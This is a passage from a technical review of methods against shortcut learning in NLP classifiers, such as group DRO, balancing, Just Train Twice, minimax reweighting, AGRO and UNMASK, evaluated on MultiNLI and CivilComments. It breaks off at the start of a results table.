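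Sagawa and colleagues had already seen the same pattern. They also drew every group with equal probability, which they call upweighting, and reached a worst-group accuracy of 64.8% on MultiNLI, compared with 66.4% for ERM and 77.7% for group DRO. Upweighting did not help, but it was not clearly worse than ERM, since both figures have a standard deviation of 1.6 points. On the image datasets, upweighting helped a great deal and came within 3 to 6 points of group DRO. The two studies are not fully independent, because Idrissi and colleagues based their code closely on the earlier work.

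### Is balancing too blunt for MultiNLI?

Idrissi and colleagues conjecture that when a shortcut is mild, balancing harms a model's general ability more than removing the shortcut helps. Only 7% of MultiNLI pairs have a negation word, so a model has to learn much more than the shortcut to do well. Balancing removes the link between negation and contradiction entirely, but it requires discarding most of the data or, with reweighting, stopping training before the model has seen all of it.

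Their only direct evidence is one sentence pair, which they describe as cherry-picked. In the premise, the narrator examines some coffee cups while remembering who brought Cynthia her coffee. In the hypothesis, the narrator forgot who prepared it. The group DRO model relied on the word "remembering" and correctly chose contradiction, while the two group-balanced models got the pair wrong. The hypothesis has none of the four negation words, so the example at least illustrates a loss of general ability.

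The group counts give the conjecture some support. About 40% of CivilComments examples mention an identity, and balancing works well there, whereas only 7% of MultiNLI pairs contain a negation word. But MultiNLI is the only one of the four datasets with such a rare cue, so this is a single case. The amount of discarded data can't be the whole explanation, because group subsampling does well on Waterbirds and CelebA while keeping 4.7% and 3.4% of the data, about the same as the 4.4% it keeps of MultiNLI. Perhaps judging whether one sentence follows from another takes more examples than recognising a waterbird.

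Weaker balancing did no better than full balancing on MultiNLI in *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). The paper compared 20 methods on 12 datasets, with 16 random settings per method and three more runs of the best setting. With group labels available, its two versions of full group balancing scored 68.8% and 72.3% on MultiNLI's worst group. Two gentler schemes, which raise the weight of small groups but not in full proportion to their rarity, scored 69.5% and 72.2%. Group DRO scored 76.0%. This is a rough test, but it counts against the idea that balancing falls short mainly because it is too strong.

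A more likely explanation is that balancing accounts for a group's size but not its difficulty. On MultiNLI, it gives a sixth of the total weight to contradictions with a negation word, where the shortcut gives the right answer. It also gives each entailed pair with a negation word more weight than any other pair, although neutral pairs with a negation word tend to be harder. Group DRO can take weight away from an easy group, even a rare one. This explanation fits Sagawa and colleagues' observation that their upweighted model seemed to emphasise the rare group too much, at the expense of the others. None of these experiments isolates the cause, however. One way to do so would be to train a new model with the group weights fixed at their averages from a group DRO run.

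### How much depends on labels for choosing the model

Every score in the main comparison depends on using group labels in the validation data to choose the model. Worst-group accuracy can peak early and then decline, so it depends heavily on when training stops and which settings are chosen. When Idrissi and colleagues instead chose models by average validation accuracy, which requires no group labels, every method lost between 10.4 and 24.4 points of worst-group accuracy, averaged over the four datasets.

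This matters for methods promoted as needing no group labels. Just Train Twice, one of the seven methods compared, trains a first model briefly and then gives more weight to the examples that model got wrong. It averaged 74.1% with group labels in the validation data, slightly ahead of ERM's 73.5%. Without them, it fell 19.7 points to 54.4%, behind ERM, which fell 15.6 points to 57.9%. Anyone who claims that a method works without group labels therefore needs to say how its developers chose the settings.

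Idrissi and colleagues conclude that group labels matter most for choosing a model and much less for training it. Yang and colleagues' results support this for CivilComments but not for MultiNLI. They tested each method with group labels in both the training and validation data, in the validation data only, and in neither. Without labels in training, the group methods treat each class as a group. Without labels in validation, the researchers chose models by worst-class accuracy, the accuracy on the class where the model does worst. The worst-group test accuracies (in %) were:

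| Dataset and method | Labels in both | Validation only | No group labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI, ERM | 66.8 | 69.5 | 66.4 |
| MultiNLI, reweighting | 68.8 | 67.8 | 64.2 |
| MultiNLI, group DRO | 76.0 | 69.3 | 64.1 |
| CivilComments, ERM | 63.7 | 63.2 | 63.2 |
| CivilComments, reweighting | 72.5 | 69.9 | 59.3 |
| CivilComments, group DRO | 70.6 | 69.5 | 61.5 |

On CivilComments, group DRO lost only 1.1 points without training labels and another 8.0 without validation labels. On MultiNLI, losing the training labels cost it 6.7 points, which wiped out its advantage over ERM. This makes sense, because the three MultiNLI classes are the same size and say nothing about negation. (ERM never uses training labels for groups, so the difference between its first two scores on MultiNLI is another sign that gaps of up to 3 points can be noise.)

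Worst-class accuracy is still a much better guide than average accuracy for choosing a model when there are no group labels. Yang and colleagues compared several selection rules on six datasets, which did not include MultiNLI, with an ideal rule that always finds the model with the best worst-group accuracy. Choosing by worst-class accuracy gave a worst-group accuracy 1.8 points below the ideal rule's on average, and choosing by average accuracy gave one 15.0 points below. On CivilComments the gaps were 3.2 and 13.7 points.

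Group labels help less if the validation set has hardly any examples of the rare groups. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, deliberately used small datasets in which the shortcut was very strong, and equally so in the training and validation data. With so few counterexamples, they found the choice of models and settings unreliable. An automated tool for finding the groups also worked poorly when the imbalance was severe. They studied only image classifiers, and applied group DRO to models that had already learned the shortcut, but the sampling problem would be the same for text. MultiNLI avoids it only because its validation set has more than 82,000 pairs.

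### Better features or a better last layer?

In a classifier such as BERT, most of the network turns the input into a representation, a list of numbers that one can think of as features. The last layer weighs those features to produce a label. A model that relies on a shortcut may have failed to learn the core feature, or it may have learned it but given it too little weight.

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, argue that the problem is mostly in the last layer. Their method, deep feature reweighting, has three steps:

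1. Train the whole model with ERM.
2. Remove the last layer and compute the representation of every example in a small set where the shortcut does not hold, such as validation data with equally large groups.
3. Train a new last layer on these representations with logistic regression, leaving the rest of the network unchanged.

Only the small set needs group labels, and the last step takes little compute. However, the comparison slightly favours this method because it trains on validation examples that most of the others use only to choose settings.

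Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, tested what group DRO improves by training models with ERM, reweighting and group DRO, then giving each model a new last layer in the same way. If group DRO had learned better features, it should have stayed ahead. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 68.8% for ERM and 90.6% for group DRO before this step, and 91.1% and 90.0% after it. On all six datasets, including MultiNLI and CivilComments, no method beat ERM by more than 1 to 2 points once the last layers had been replaced.

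Training a new last layer did not improve the best group DRO models, so their own last layers were already close to ideal. It did greatly improve many group DRO models that had trained for too long. Those models evidently still contained information about the core feature, but their last layers no longer used it well. If so, much of the damage that early stopping prevents occurs in the last layer.

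However, Waterbirds is a weak test of feature learning. An image model that had never trained on Waterbirds reached 88.2% with only a new last layer, because it had already learned most of the features it needed in general pretraining. This may also be why subsampling does so little harm there.

For the negation shortcut, the evidence conflicts. In Yang and colleagues' comparison, with group labels available, last-layer retraining scored 69.6% on CivilComments, close to group DRO's 70.6%. On MultiNLI it scored 68.5%, which is 7.5 points below group DRO and only 1.7 above ERM. If ERM's features were as good as group DRO's, retraining the last layer should have closed most of that gap. The two teams tuned their models differently, which may explain some of the disagreement. Yang and colleagues conclude that ERM's features are good enough for some kinds of shift in the data but not for others.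 They class MultiNLI's main problem as the rarity of negation words, not a strong spurious correlation, and in such cases they expect better features to help more than a better last layer.

The core feature may also be present in earlier layers but missing from the final representation. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) report in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* that important information is sometimes lost before the last layer. They trained the new classifier on selected features from all layers instead, which significantly improved worst-group accuracy on several standard benchmarks.

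### Balancing when only the classes are known

Class balancing needs no group labels in training, and Idrissi and colleagues recommend class reweighting when such labels are missing. In *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024) tested this in long training runs, using BERT on CivilComments without early stopping. Worst-group accuracy collapsed during training until it was no better than without balancing. They believe the model overfits the smallest group of toxic comments, which it sees repeatedly. Well-timed early stopping seems to prevent the collapse, but the right time is hard to find without group labels.

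Class subsampling avoids the repetition, but the results on it are hard to reconcile. Idrissi and colleagues advise against it because it scored 10 points below ERM on CivilComments. They suggest it may delete too many examples from the worst group. LaBonte and colleagues find that it can work well unless the larger class contains a small group, which subsampling would shrink further. Waterbirds has such a group, but CivilComments does not, since 38% of its non-toxic comments mention an identity. About 11,600 of these comments would remain after cutting the non-toxic class to the size of the toxic one, so the poor score on CivilComments remains unexplained.

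LaBonte and colleagues propose combining the two techniques by first deleting part of the larger class and then reweighting what is left. On CivilComments, the best version cut the ratio of non-toxic to toxic comments from about 8:1 to 3:1 and reached a worst-group accuracy of 77.6%. Selecting by worst-class accuracy gave the same version, so this result did not depend on group labels. The score is higher than any in Idrissi and colleagues' comparison, including those of methods that train with group labels. The training set-ups differ too much for a direct ranking, but the gap suggests that details of the set-up can matter as much as the choice between group DRO and balancing.

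Balancing also affects whether larger models help. Pham and colleagues, who did not balance the classes, found that larger pretrained models did as well or better on the worst group. LaBonte and colleagues tested five sizes of BERT on CivilComments and found that larger models did better only with a suitable form of class balancing. Without balancing, or with an unsuitable form, larger models did no better or did worse. On MultiNLI, whose classes are already balanced, larger models did better anyway.

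## What can be done when nobody has labelled the groups?

Group DRO and group balancing require a group label for each training example, and people can't label groups for a shortcut they haven't noticed. Several methods use the model's errors instead. If a model has learned that a negation word means contradiction, it should fit contradictions with negation words quickly and fit entailed and neutral pairs with negation words more slowly. The examples it gets wrong or learns late would then be the ones that contradict the shortcut, and giving them more weight would have roughly the same effect as using group labels.

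There is some evidence that high training loss can help identify examples that contradict a shortcut. Korakakis and Vlachos (2023), in *Improving the robustness of NLI models with minimax training*, compared MultiNLI pairs with high word overlap. The entailed pairs, which fit the overlap shortcut, mostly had low losses during training, while the non-entailed pairs made up most of the high-loss examples. However, this comparison covers only two kinds of pair. An example can also have a high loss because it is hard, unusual or mislabelled, so a method that upweights errors will upweight those examples too.

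### Just Train Twice

The simplest method comes from Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice* (JTT):

1. Train a model with ERM, but stop after a chosen number of steps, before it can fit the exceptions to the shortcut.
2. Run this model on the training data and collect every example it gets wrong (the error set).
3. Build a new training set that contains each of these errors λ times and every other example once.
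4. Train a second model on the new set with ERM.

Liu and colleagues measured these test accuracies (in %) on the two language datasets. CVaR DRO minimises the loss on the worst fraction α of individual examples.

| Method | MultiNLI, average | MultiNLI, worst group | CivilComments, average | CivilComments, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 82.4 | 67.9 | 92.6 | 57.4 |
| CVaR DRO | 82.0 | 68.0 | 92.5 | 60.5 |
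| JTT | 78.6 | 72.6 | 91.1 | 69.3 |
| Group DRO | 81.4 | 77.7 | 88.9 | 69.9 |

JTT closed 75% of the gap in worst-group accuracy between ERM and group DRO, averaged over CivilComments, MultiNLI and two image datasets. It closed about 95% of the gap on CivilComments but only 48% on MultiNLI. The CivilComments result is weaker evidence than it looks, because balancing toxic and non-toxic comments does about as well as group DRO on that dataset.

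The error set for MultiNLI is a very rough guide to the worst group, neutral pairs with a negation word. These pairs make up 1.0% of the training data and only 2.2% of the error set. The error set contains 67% of them, but these figures imply that the first model got about 30% of all training pairs wrong, or some 60,000.

JTT can still weaken the shortcut because its errors are spread unevenly among the pairs with a negation word. The make-up of the error set implies that it contains about 67% of the neutral pairs with a negation word and 35% of the entailed ones, but only 6% of the contradictions. If each error counted five times, contradictions would fall from 76% of the negated pairs to about 56%. However, most of the extra weight goes to pairs without a negation word, which may be why JTT lowers average accuracy on MultiNLI by 3.8 points and group DRO lowers it by only 1.0.

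An experiment on Waterbirds also suggests that the proportion of each group in the error set matters more than which individual images it contains. When Liu and colleagues replaced each image in the error set with a random one from the same group, worst-group accuracy fell by only 0.7 points.

Collecting the errors only once helped. On Waterbirds, recomputing the error set after every 10 passes through the data gave a worst-group accuracy of 77.1%, compared with 88.6% for every 50 passes. CVaR DRO picks its worst examples again at each step, and on MultiNLI the worst group's share of those examples steadily shrank during training. Liu and colleagues leave open why a fixed set works better.

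JTT needs no group labels for training, but someone has to choose λ and when to stop the first model. Liu and colleagues chose both by worst-group accuracy on labelled validation data, so they still had to know the shortcut. Without such labels, JTT loses its advantage over ERM. The labelled set can be small. On Waterbirds, about 120 validation images gave a worst-group accuracy of 86.9%, although half that number gave only 76.0%. JTT may not work at all if the first model makes too few errors. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) left JTT out of its CivilComments tests because BERT's error rate of about 3% was too low.

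### An adversary that sets the weights

In adversarial reweighting, the weights change throughout training, and a second model may set them. The minimax training of Korakakis and Vlachos pairs the main model, the learner, with a small auxiliary network:

1. Train the learner with ERM for three passes through the data, so that it picks up the shortcut.
2. Draw a batch of examples. The auxiliary network takes each example and its label and outputs a weight between 0 and 1.
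3. Rescale the weights so that they average 1 over the batch, then add 1 to each.
4. Update the learner to lower the weighted loss.
5. Update the auxiliary to raise the same weighted loss. Then go back to step 2.

As a formula, the objective is:

min over θ of max over φ of Σ g_φ(x_i, y_i) × ℓ(f_θ(x_i), y_i)

Here f_θ is the learner and g_φ is the auxiliary. Without the rescaling, the auxiliary could maximise the sum by giving every example a weight of 1, which would turn the method back into ERM. After training, the learner works without the auxiliary.

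The table shows BERT-base accuracies (in %). Shortcuts from MultiNLI, FEVER and QQP fail on the HANS, Symmetric and PAWS tests, respectively. The last two columns show variants that test how the method works.

| Test data | ERM | Minimax | Minimax without the added 1 | Minimax with inverted weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 84.4 | 83.6 | 80.1 | 84.3 |
| HANS | 62.6 | 72.8 | 69.9 | 59.6 |
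| FEVER | 85.7 | 85.4 | 81.7 | 85.5 |
| Symmetric | 55.1 | 62.5 | 61.7 | 53.2 |
| QQP | 90.8 | 87.9 | 83.8 | 90.6 |
| PAWS | 36.0 | 53.7 | 51.3 | 31.2 |

Minimax training gained 10.2 points on HANS, 7.4 on Symmetric and 17.7 on PAWS. In-distribution accuracy fell by 0.8 points on MultiNLI, 0.3 on FEVER and 2.9 on QQP. The gains are far larger than the variation between runs, but they don't mean the shortcuts are gone. About 69% of the PAWS pairs made from Quora questions are not paraphrases, so a model that always answered "not a paraphrase" would beat BERT's 53.7%.

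As a control, Korakakis and Vlachos inverted the weights, so that the examples with the lowest weights received the highest and vice versa, but kept the examples in the same order. Scores on all three hard tests fell below ERM's. The gains therefore depend on which examples get the weight, and do not come merely from longer training, which is known to help on HANS.

Leaving out the added 1 lets the weights of some easy examples fall to zero, which removes them from training. This lowered in-distribution scores by another 3.5 to 4.1 points and didn't improve scores on the hard tests. The model evidently still learns something about the task from the easy examples.

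Larger models also benefited. Korakakis and Vlachos tested BERT-large, RoBERTa-large and XLNet-large, which have 340 to 355 million parameters. Accuracy rose by 2.5 to 5.7 points on HANS, 6.0 to 9.1 on Symmetric and 17.8 to 19.2 on PAWS. The smaller gains on HANS make sense, since these models already scored 72% to 76% there with ordinary training, compared with 45% or lower on PAWS.

The researchers also planted a shortcut by putting a label in front of each MultiNLI hypothesis. In training, this was the correct label with a set probability and a random one otherwise. In the test data, it was always random. As they made the planted label more reliable in training, ordinary BERT's test accuracy fell rapidly, while the minimax model's fell much less. This is good evidence that the method can deal with a shortcut it was not designed for, although a label at the start of a sentence is much easier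 to detect than most real shortcuts.

The method is sensitive to how long the learner trains alone in step 1. HANS accuracy was high after two or three passes over the data but lower with fewer or more. A learner that trains too briefly has not yet picked up the shortcut, and one that trains too long starts to fit the exceptions, so in both cases its losses are less useful for telling apart the examples that follow the shortcut and those that don't. A larger auxiliary improved HANS accuracy up to a point, then tended to give every example a high weight. Minimax training needs no group labels, but someone has to choose these settings, and HANS scores can guide that choice only because people already know about the shortcut HANS tests.

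It is not obvious why weights that keep changing work here when a fixed error set was better for JTT. One possible reason is that the auxiliary is a small network that takes only averaged word vectors as input. It probably can't distinguish individual examples, so its weights may follow broader patterns and change more smoothly.

### An adversary that draws the groups

Separate weights for thousands of examples say little about what the shortcut is. AGRO, a method by Paranjape, Dasigi and colleagues (2022), in *AGRO*, looks for groups instead, by searching for the grouping with the highest worst-group loss:

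1. Split the training data into parts and predict the labels in each part with an ERM model trained on the others. (A model tested on its own training data would make too few errors.)
2. Describe each example by its label, the predicted probabilities, and its representations before and after fine-tuning.
3. Cluster the examples by representation, label and prediction, using an existing tool called DOMINO. Train a small network, the grouper, to reproduce the clusters. It gives each example a probability of belonging to each group.
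4. Keep the main model fixed and adjust the grouper to raise the loss of the worst groups.
5. Keep the grouper fixed and train the main model on its groups with group DRO.

The grouper starts from the clusters in step 3 because, from a random start, it puts every example into the same group, and group DRO with a single group is just ERM. Repeating these steps after the first round brought no gain.

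Paranjape and colleagues tested AGRO on MultiNLI with DeBERTa-base, a newer relative of BERT, and measured accuracy on the worst groups for two known shortcuts (in %):

| Method | Average | Negation | Word overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.0 | 75.8 | 45.5 |
| Group DRO with negation labels | 84.8 | 84.2 | 43.1 |
| AGRO | 85.3 | 82.3 | 51.8 |

Group DRO helped only against the shortcut marked in its group labels, whereas AGRO helped against both. Part of AGRO's gain comes from clustering alone. In a separate comparison, group DRO on the DOMINO clusters scored 76.8% on the negation group, 2.8 points above ERM, and the adversarial step added another 2.4 points.

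AGRO did slightly worse than ERM on HANS (73.1% against 74.6%), even though HANS tests the overlap shortcut. The ERM baseline is also uncertain, because the paper's appendix lists a worst-group accuracy of 84.8% for ordinary DeBERTa-base, which would beat AGRO. This may be a misprint, since the paper's other figures for that model are 74–78%. On CivilComments, AGRO raised accuracy on three groups of toxic comments from 53–58% to 66–72%, but using the two classes as groups gave 78–89%.

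AGRO can choose its final model without group labels, by accuracy on the worst groups it has found. On MultiNLI, choosing by accuracy on the known worst group gave the same result. However, someone has to set the number of groups and the fraction α that counts as worst, and performance is sensitive to both. According to the appendix, Paranjape and colleagues tuned α by accuracy on the known worst group, so their results depended on some knowledge of the shortcut.

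People can at least inspect the groups. In MultiNLI, AGRO found neutral pairs with words such as "all" or "only", and contradictions in which the two sentences contain antonyms or different numbers. In a small study, annotators saw examples from a group and chose which of two other examples belonged with them. They were right 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A person still has to decide whether a pattern is a shortcut. Different numbers, for example, are often what makes two sentences contradict each other.

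### Training a weak model to capture the shortcut

Another approach is to make the second model weak on purpose. Shortcuts are easy to learn, so a model with little capacity or little data should learn them and not much else. The main model can then focus on the examples the weak one gets wrong.

The method in *Learning from others' mistakes* (2020) uses a product of experts, which combines the predictions of two models. It first trains the weak model with the usual loss and freezes it. It then trains the main model on the sum of the two models' scores for each label j:

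combined score_j = weak score_j + main score_j

Suppose the main model starts with equal scores for all labels, so that the combined prediction is the same as the weak model's. The usual loss pushes up the correct label's score with a strength of 1 minus that label's combined probability. This strength is 0.1 when the weak model gives the correct label a probability of 0.9, and 0.95 when it gives a probability of 0.05. The main model therefore learns mostly from examples where the weak model gives the correct label a low probability.

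*Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases* (2020) introduces self-debiasing, which trains a weak model with the same architecture as the main model but on only a small part of the training data. Existing methods then reduce the weight of examples that the weak model flags as likely to contain a shortcut. *End-to-End Self-Debiasing Framework for Robust NLU Training* (Ghaddar, Langlais and colleagues, 2021) derives the weak model from the lower layers of the main model and trains both at the same time.

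Korakakis and Vlachos list published BERT-base results for these methods next to their own. Product of experts with a very small BERT as the weak model scored 67.9% on HANS, and self-debiasing scored 69.7%, compared with 72.8% for minimax training. Self-debiasing did better on PAWS, with 57.2%, but lost 5.6 points on QQP. Product of experts reached 66.2% on Symmetric when the designers knew the shortcut and built the weak model around it, higher than any method without that knowledge.

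One objection is that the weak model may not learn the same shortcuts as the main one. Amirkhani and Pilehvar (2021) tested this in *Don't Discard All the Biased Instances* with two weak models, a small BERT and a BERT that saw only the hypothesis or claim. In examples that both the main model and the weak model classified correctly, they removed one word at a time, measured how much each removal changed each model's score for the correct label, and compared the two patterns. Human annotators judged 1,000 examples and largely agreed with this measure of similarity. On MultiNLI, the main model relied on clearly different words from either weak model in 32% of the examples. On FEVER, the figure was about a third for the claim-only model and close to half for the small BERT.

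In one such example, the weak model chose contradiction mostly because of the word "never", while the main model also used "worked" in the premise and "never worked" in the hypothesis. Giving this example less weight wastes useful training data. But Amirkhani and Pilehvar point out that the main model could be using another shortcut. They also found that the two models usually relied on the same cues when the correct answer was contradiction, so the objection is weaker for the negation shortcut than for shortcuts that favour entailment.

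The developer chooses how weak to make the second model. If it is too weak, it may miss the shortcut, and if it is too strong, it learns the task itself and marks good examples as suspect.

*Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning* (Korakakis, Vlachos and Weller, 2025) includes a newer comparison with BERT-base, in which all the methods except ERM performed similarly. Averaged over out-of-distribution tests for MultiNLI, FEVER and QQP, accuracy was 50.7% for ERM, 61.0% for product of experts, 62.2% for JTT, 62.4% for the small weak model, 62.9% for minimax training and 63.2% for group DRO. Minimax training almost matched group DRO without information about which examples break the shortcut, but its in-distribution accuracy was 1.5 points lower.

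In response to Izmailov and colleagues' finding that reweighting mainly improves the last layer, Korakakis and colleagues propose a method called InterpoLL that changes the representations directly. A small model first sorts the training examples into those it gets right and those it gets wrong. Whenever the main model trains on an example from the first set, the method mixes in the representation of a random example from the second set with the same label:

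mixed representation = (1 − λ) × easy example + λ × hard example

The share λ is a random number between 0 and 0.5, so the easy example always dominates. The shortcut then becomes a less reliable guide to the label. InterpoLL scored 67.1% on the same tests, 3.9 points above group DRO, and lost only 0.4 points in-distribution compared with ERM. It also helped models that generate text, raising GPT-2 large from 70.8% to 77.4% on HANS and T5-3B from 78.9% to 84.5%. However, the method relies on a weak model's errors, so the objection about different shortcuts also applies to it.

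### Estimating the groups from a smaller labelled set

If people know the shortcut but can't label all the training data, they can label some of it and predict the rest. Ghosal and Li (2023), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Probabilistic Group*, train a classifier on the labelled part to predict the shortcut attribute, such as whether a comment mentions an identity. Their method, PG-DRO, does not force each example into the most likely group but keeps the probabilities. A toxic comment with a 70% chance of mentioning an identity counts as 0.7 of an example in one toxic group and 0.3 in the other. The objective is:

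min over θ of max over g of { (1 / ñ_g) Σ q_ig × (loss on example i) + C / √ñ_g }

Here q_ig is the probability that example i belongs to group g, and ñ_g is the sum of these probabilities over all examples. The last term is the adjustment for small groups that Sagawa and colleagues proposed. If every probability is 0 or 1, the objective becomes group DRO with that adjustment.

PG-DRO, with group labels only in the validation data, reached a worst-group accuracy of 78.9% on MultiNLI and 73.6% on CivilComments. Group DRO, with all the group labels, reached 77.5% and 69.1%. The MultiNLI difference is about the size of the variation between runs, so it is safer to say that PG-DRO matched group DRO there.

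It is less clear whether the probabilities themselves help with text. Ghosal and Li isolated the effect of using probabilities only on images, where the same classifier gave a worst-group accuracy of 91.0% on Waterbirds with probabilities and 88.0% with definite groups. Some Waterbirds pictures contain both land and water, so their true group is unclear. MultiNLI does not have this ambiguity, because a hypothesis either contains one of the four negation words or does not.

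The labelled set for MultiNLI was large, since the validation data have more than 82,000 pairs. On CelebA, 988 labelled images were enough to reach 89.4%. Ghosal and Li also have a version that needs no group labels, but they tested it only on images. All versions require someone to identify the shortcut first.

### Finding shortcuts automatically

UNMASK, which Ravuru and Srivastava published in August 2026, looks for shortcuts that can be written as a short rule, such as "the hypothesis contains a negation word". It works in four stages:

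1. A large language model reads 5,000 training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, each with a line of code that checks whether an example has the pattern.
2. Statistical tests keep the patterns that are associated with a label in one part of the data and again in another.
3. For each remaining pattern, a language model edits examples to remove it without changing the correct label. The code checks that the pattern is gone, and a second language model checks that the label still holds. If the classifier's probability for the associated label drops significantly, the classifier was relying on the pattern.
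4. The code for the confirmed patterns sorts the training data into groups, which existing methods can then use.

The third stage matters because a model does not necessarily use every correlation in its training data. UNMASK found ten patterns in MultiNLI, including negation and three forms of word overlap. BERT relied on nine of them and RoBERTa on six. Neither model relied on the pattern that combined "always" or "every" in the premise with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis, even though it multiplied the odds of the associated label by ten. In a check on two sets of film reviews, the statistical tests flagged words that express sentiment, but none of the 13 that Ravuru and Srivastava could test was a shortcut.

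On CivilComments, UNMASK recovered six of the eight identities without any identity labels, missing only "male" and "female". Deep feature reweighting, which retrains only the last layer on balanced groups, then raised BERT's worst-group accuracy from 59.0% to 71.8%, about the same as the 70.1% that Kirichenko and colleagues reached with hand-labelled groups. A simpler search for single words that predict the label, followed by the same statistical tests, gave 68.2%.

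The results on NLI are weaker. Deep feature reweighting did not help there. The best method, a form of product of experts, raised BERT's HANS accuracy from 52.4% to 65.0%, with a standard deviation of 4.4 points. This is a large gain, but the final score is well below the 72.8% that Korakakis and Vlachos report for minimax training.

Ravuru and Srivastava also ran the first two stages on RewardBench 2, a collection of answers that people preferred or rejected. In some parts of the data, length, formatting and apologetic refusals predicted which answer people preferred. They did not test a model, so this shows only that the correlations exist.

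UNMASK replaces much of the human labelling with the judgement of language models. In a sample of 100 accepted edits, 94 kept the correct label. The edits can change other things too, and often remove several patterns at once, so the measured effect may overstate how much a model relies on any one of them. UNMASK cannot find shortcuts based on topic or style if no simple rule can express them. People also have to choose the debiasing method, since the best one for CivilComments did not help on NLI. They should read the list of patterns before using it, because one of the ten that UNMASK confirmed on CivilComments was derogatory language, which is close to what makes a comment toxic.

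## When does worst-group training fail, and what does it cost?

Worst-group training lowers accuracy on data like the training data, even when someone has found the shortcut and labelled every group correctly. This is because the model stops using the shortcut, which is a useful cue on such data.

### Why dropping a useful cue lowers average accuracy

Suppose a model has to choose between two labels using two cues. The core cue points to the correct label 80% of the time and the shortcut 90% of the time, independently of each other given the label. In 100 typical examples, the cues would do this:

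| | Shortcut right | Shortcut wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Core cue right | 72 | 8 |
| Core cue wrong | 18 | 2 |

The cues disagree on 26 of the 100 examples, and the shortcut is right on 18 of those. The most accurate rule is therefore to always follow the shortcut, which scores 90% on average but 0% where the shortcut fails. Using only the core cue scores 80% both where the shortcut works (72 of 90) and where it fails (8 of 10). No training method can avoid this 10-point loss in average accuracy, because the model has no other information. Compromises are possible, but they lose much more accuracy where the shortcut fails than they gain on average. If the model follows the shortcut in a tenth of the disagreements, its average accuracy rises from 80% to 81%, but its accuracy where the shortcut fails drops from 80% to 72%.

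Which rule is better depends on where people will use the model. The shortcut rule is right exactly as often as the shortcut holds, so the core-cue rule is more accurate when the shortcut holds in fewer than 80% of cases.

*Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) gives a version in which each cue is a number that varies around a mean whose sign depends on the label. Where the shortcut holds, the best linear rule weights each cue in proportion to its strength. Where the shortcut is reversed, the best rule gives the shortcut the same weight with the opposite sign. If the core cue alone is right 80% of the time and the shortcut alone 90%, the first rule scores 94% where the shortcut holds and 27% where it is reversed. Each group could reach 94% with its own rule, but a model that can't tell the groups apart has to use one rule for both.

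These examples assume that the core cue is unreliable. *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (Khani and Liang, 2020) shows that removing a shortcut can lower accuracy even when the core features fully determine the answer, if there are too few training examples. Let the correct answer be 2z₁ + 2z₂ and the shortcut be s = z₁ + αz₂. The only training example has z₁ = 1 and z₂ = 0, so s = 1 and the answer is 2. Without the shortcut, the model with the smallest weights that fits this example is 2z₁, which ignores z₂. With the shortcut, it is z₁ + s, which equals 2z₁ + αz₂. For any α between 0 and 4, the second model is closer to the truth, because the shortcut carries information about z₂ that the training data lack. The loss of accuracy from this cause should shrink with more data, as it did when Khani and Liang enlarged the training set in an experiment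 on digit images.

They also trained a simple classifier on 500 online comments that each contained one of 17 identity terms. Hiding the terms lowered overall accuracy only from 90.1% to 89.0%, but accuracy on toxic comments containing "gay" fell by 40 points, while accuracy on non-toxic ones rose by 19. Some of the lost accuracy was not worth keeping, because annotators had labelled comments such as "username is gay" as toxic. The classifier that saw the terms was only 74.9% accurate when a comment counted as correct only if the classifier was right whichever of the 17 terms appeared in it.

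Group DRO lowers average accuracy by a point or two on MultiNLI, where 7% of pairs contain a negation word. The drop can be larger when a shortcut affects more of the data.

### When the groups do not match the shortcut

Group DRO weights whole groups, so if examples that contradict a shortcut share a group with examples that reinforce it, group DRO cannot raise the weight of one without the other.

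Zhou, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Examining and Combating Spurious Features under Distribution Shift*, illustrate this with a shortcut S and a label Y that can each be 0 or 1. In reality they are unrelated, but in the training data they tend to match. With 100 examples in each group, their example looks like this:

| | S = 0, Y = 0 | S = 0, Y = 1 | S = 1, Y = 0 | S = 1, Y = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
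| Group 1 | 25 | 25 | 0 | 50 |
| Group 2 | 50 | 0 | 25 | 25 |

Group 2 has all the examples that break the link between S = 1 and Y = 1. Giving it more weight weakens that link but strengthens the one between S = 0 and Y = 0. Giving Group 1 more weight does the reverse. The rule "Y equals S" is right on 75 examples in each group, so its accuracy is 75% under any mixture of the two. Because a model that follows this rule is equally accurate in both groups, the group accuracies would not reveal the shortcut.

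Zhou and colleagues built the same conflict into MultiNLI. They put all pairs without a negation word into one group. The second group combined contradictions containing "nobody" or "nothing" with entailed and neutral pairs containing "no" or "never". The third group swapped the two sets of words. Raising the weight of the second group teaches a model that "never" does not imply contradiction, but it also teaches the model that "nobody" does.

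The second test used about 100,000 tweets labelled hateful, abusive, spam or normal. A classifier had sorted them into four dialects, which served as the groups. Grouping by dialect is a more natural mistake, since people often know where their data come from but not which shortcuts they contain. About 60% of the tweets in African American English are labelled "abusive", compared with 18% of those in the dialect category associated with white speakers. Giving a dialect more weight does not change how often its tweets have that label.

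Their remedy, group-conditional DRO (GC-DRO), weights both groups and individual examples:

1. At every step, raise the weights of the groups with the highest losses, up to a cap.
2. About once per pass through the data, rank the examples in each group by loss.
3. Give those at the top of each ranking a weight of 1/β, and the rest a weight equal to the group's share of the training data.
4. Train on each example with its group weight multiplied by its own weight.

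The share of a group's examples that gets the high weight shrinks as the group gets larger. With β = 0.2, the setting for MultiNLI, this share is nearly 20% in the two small groups but under 2% in the group without negation. Like methods that infer groups, this method thus uses high loss as a sign that an example breaks a shortcut.

Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa and measured worst-group accuracy on groups that did match the shortcuts. The results (in %) are averages over five runs:

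| Method | MultiNLI, worst group | MultiNLI, average | Tweets, worst group | Tweets, average |
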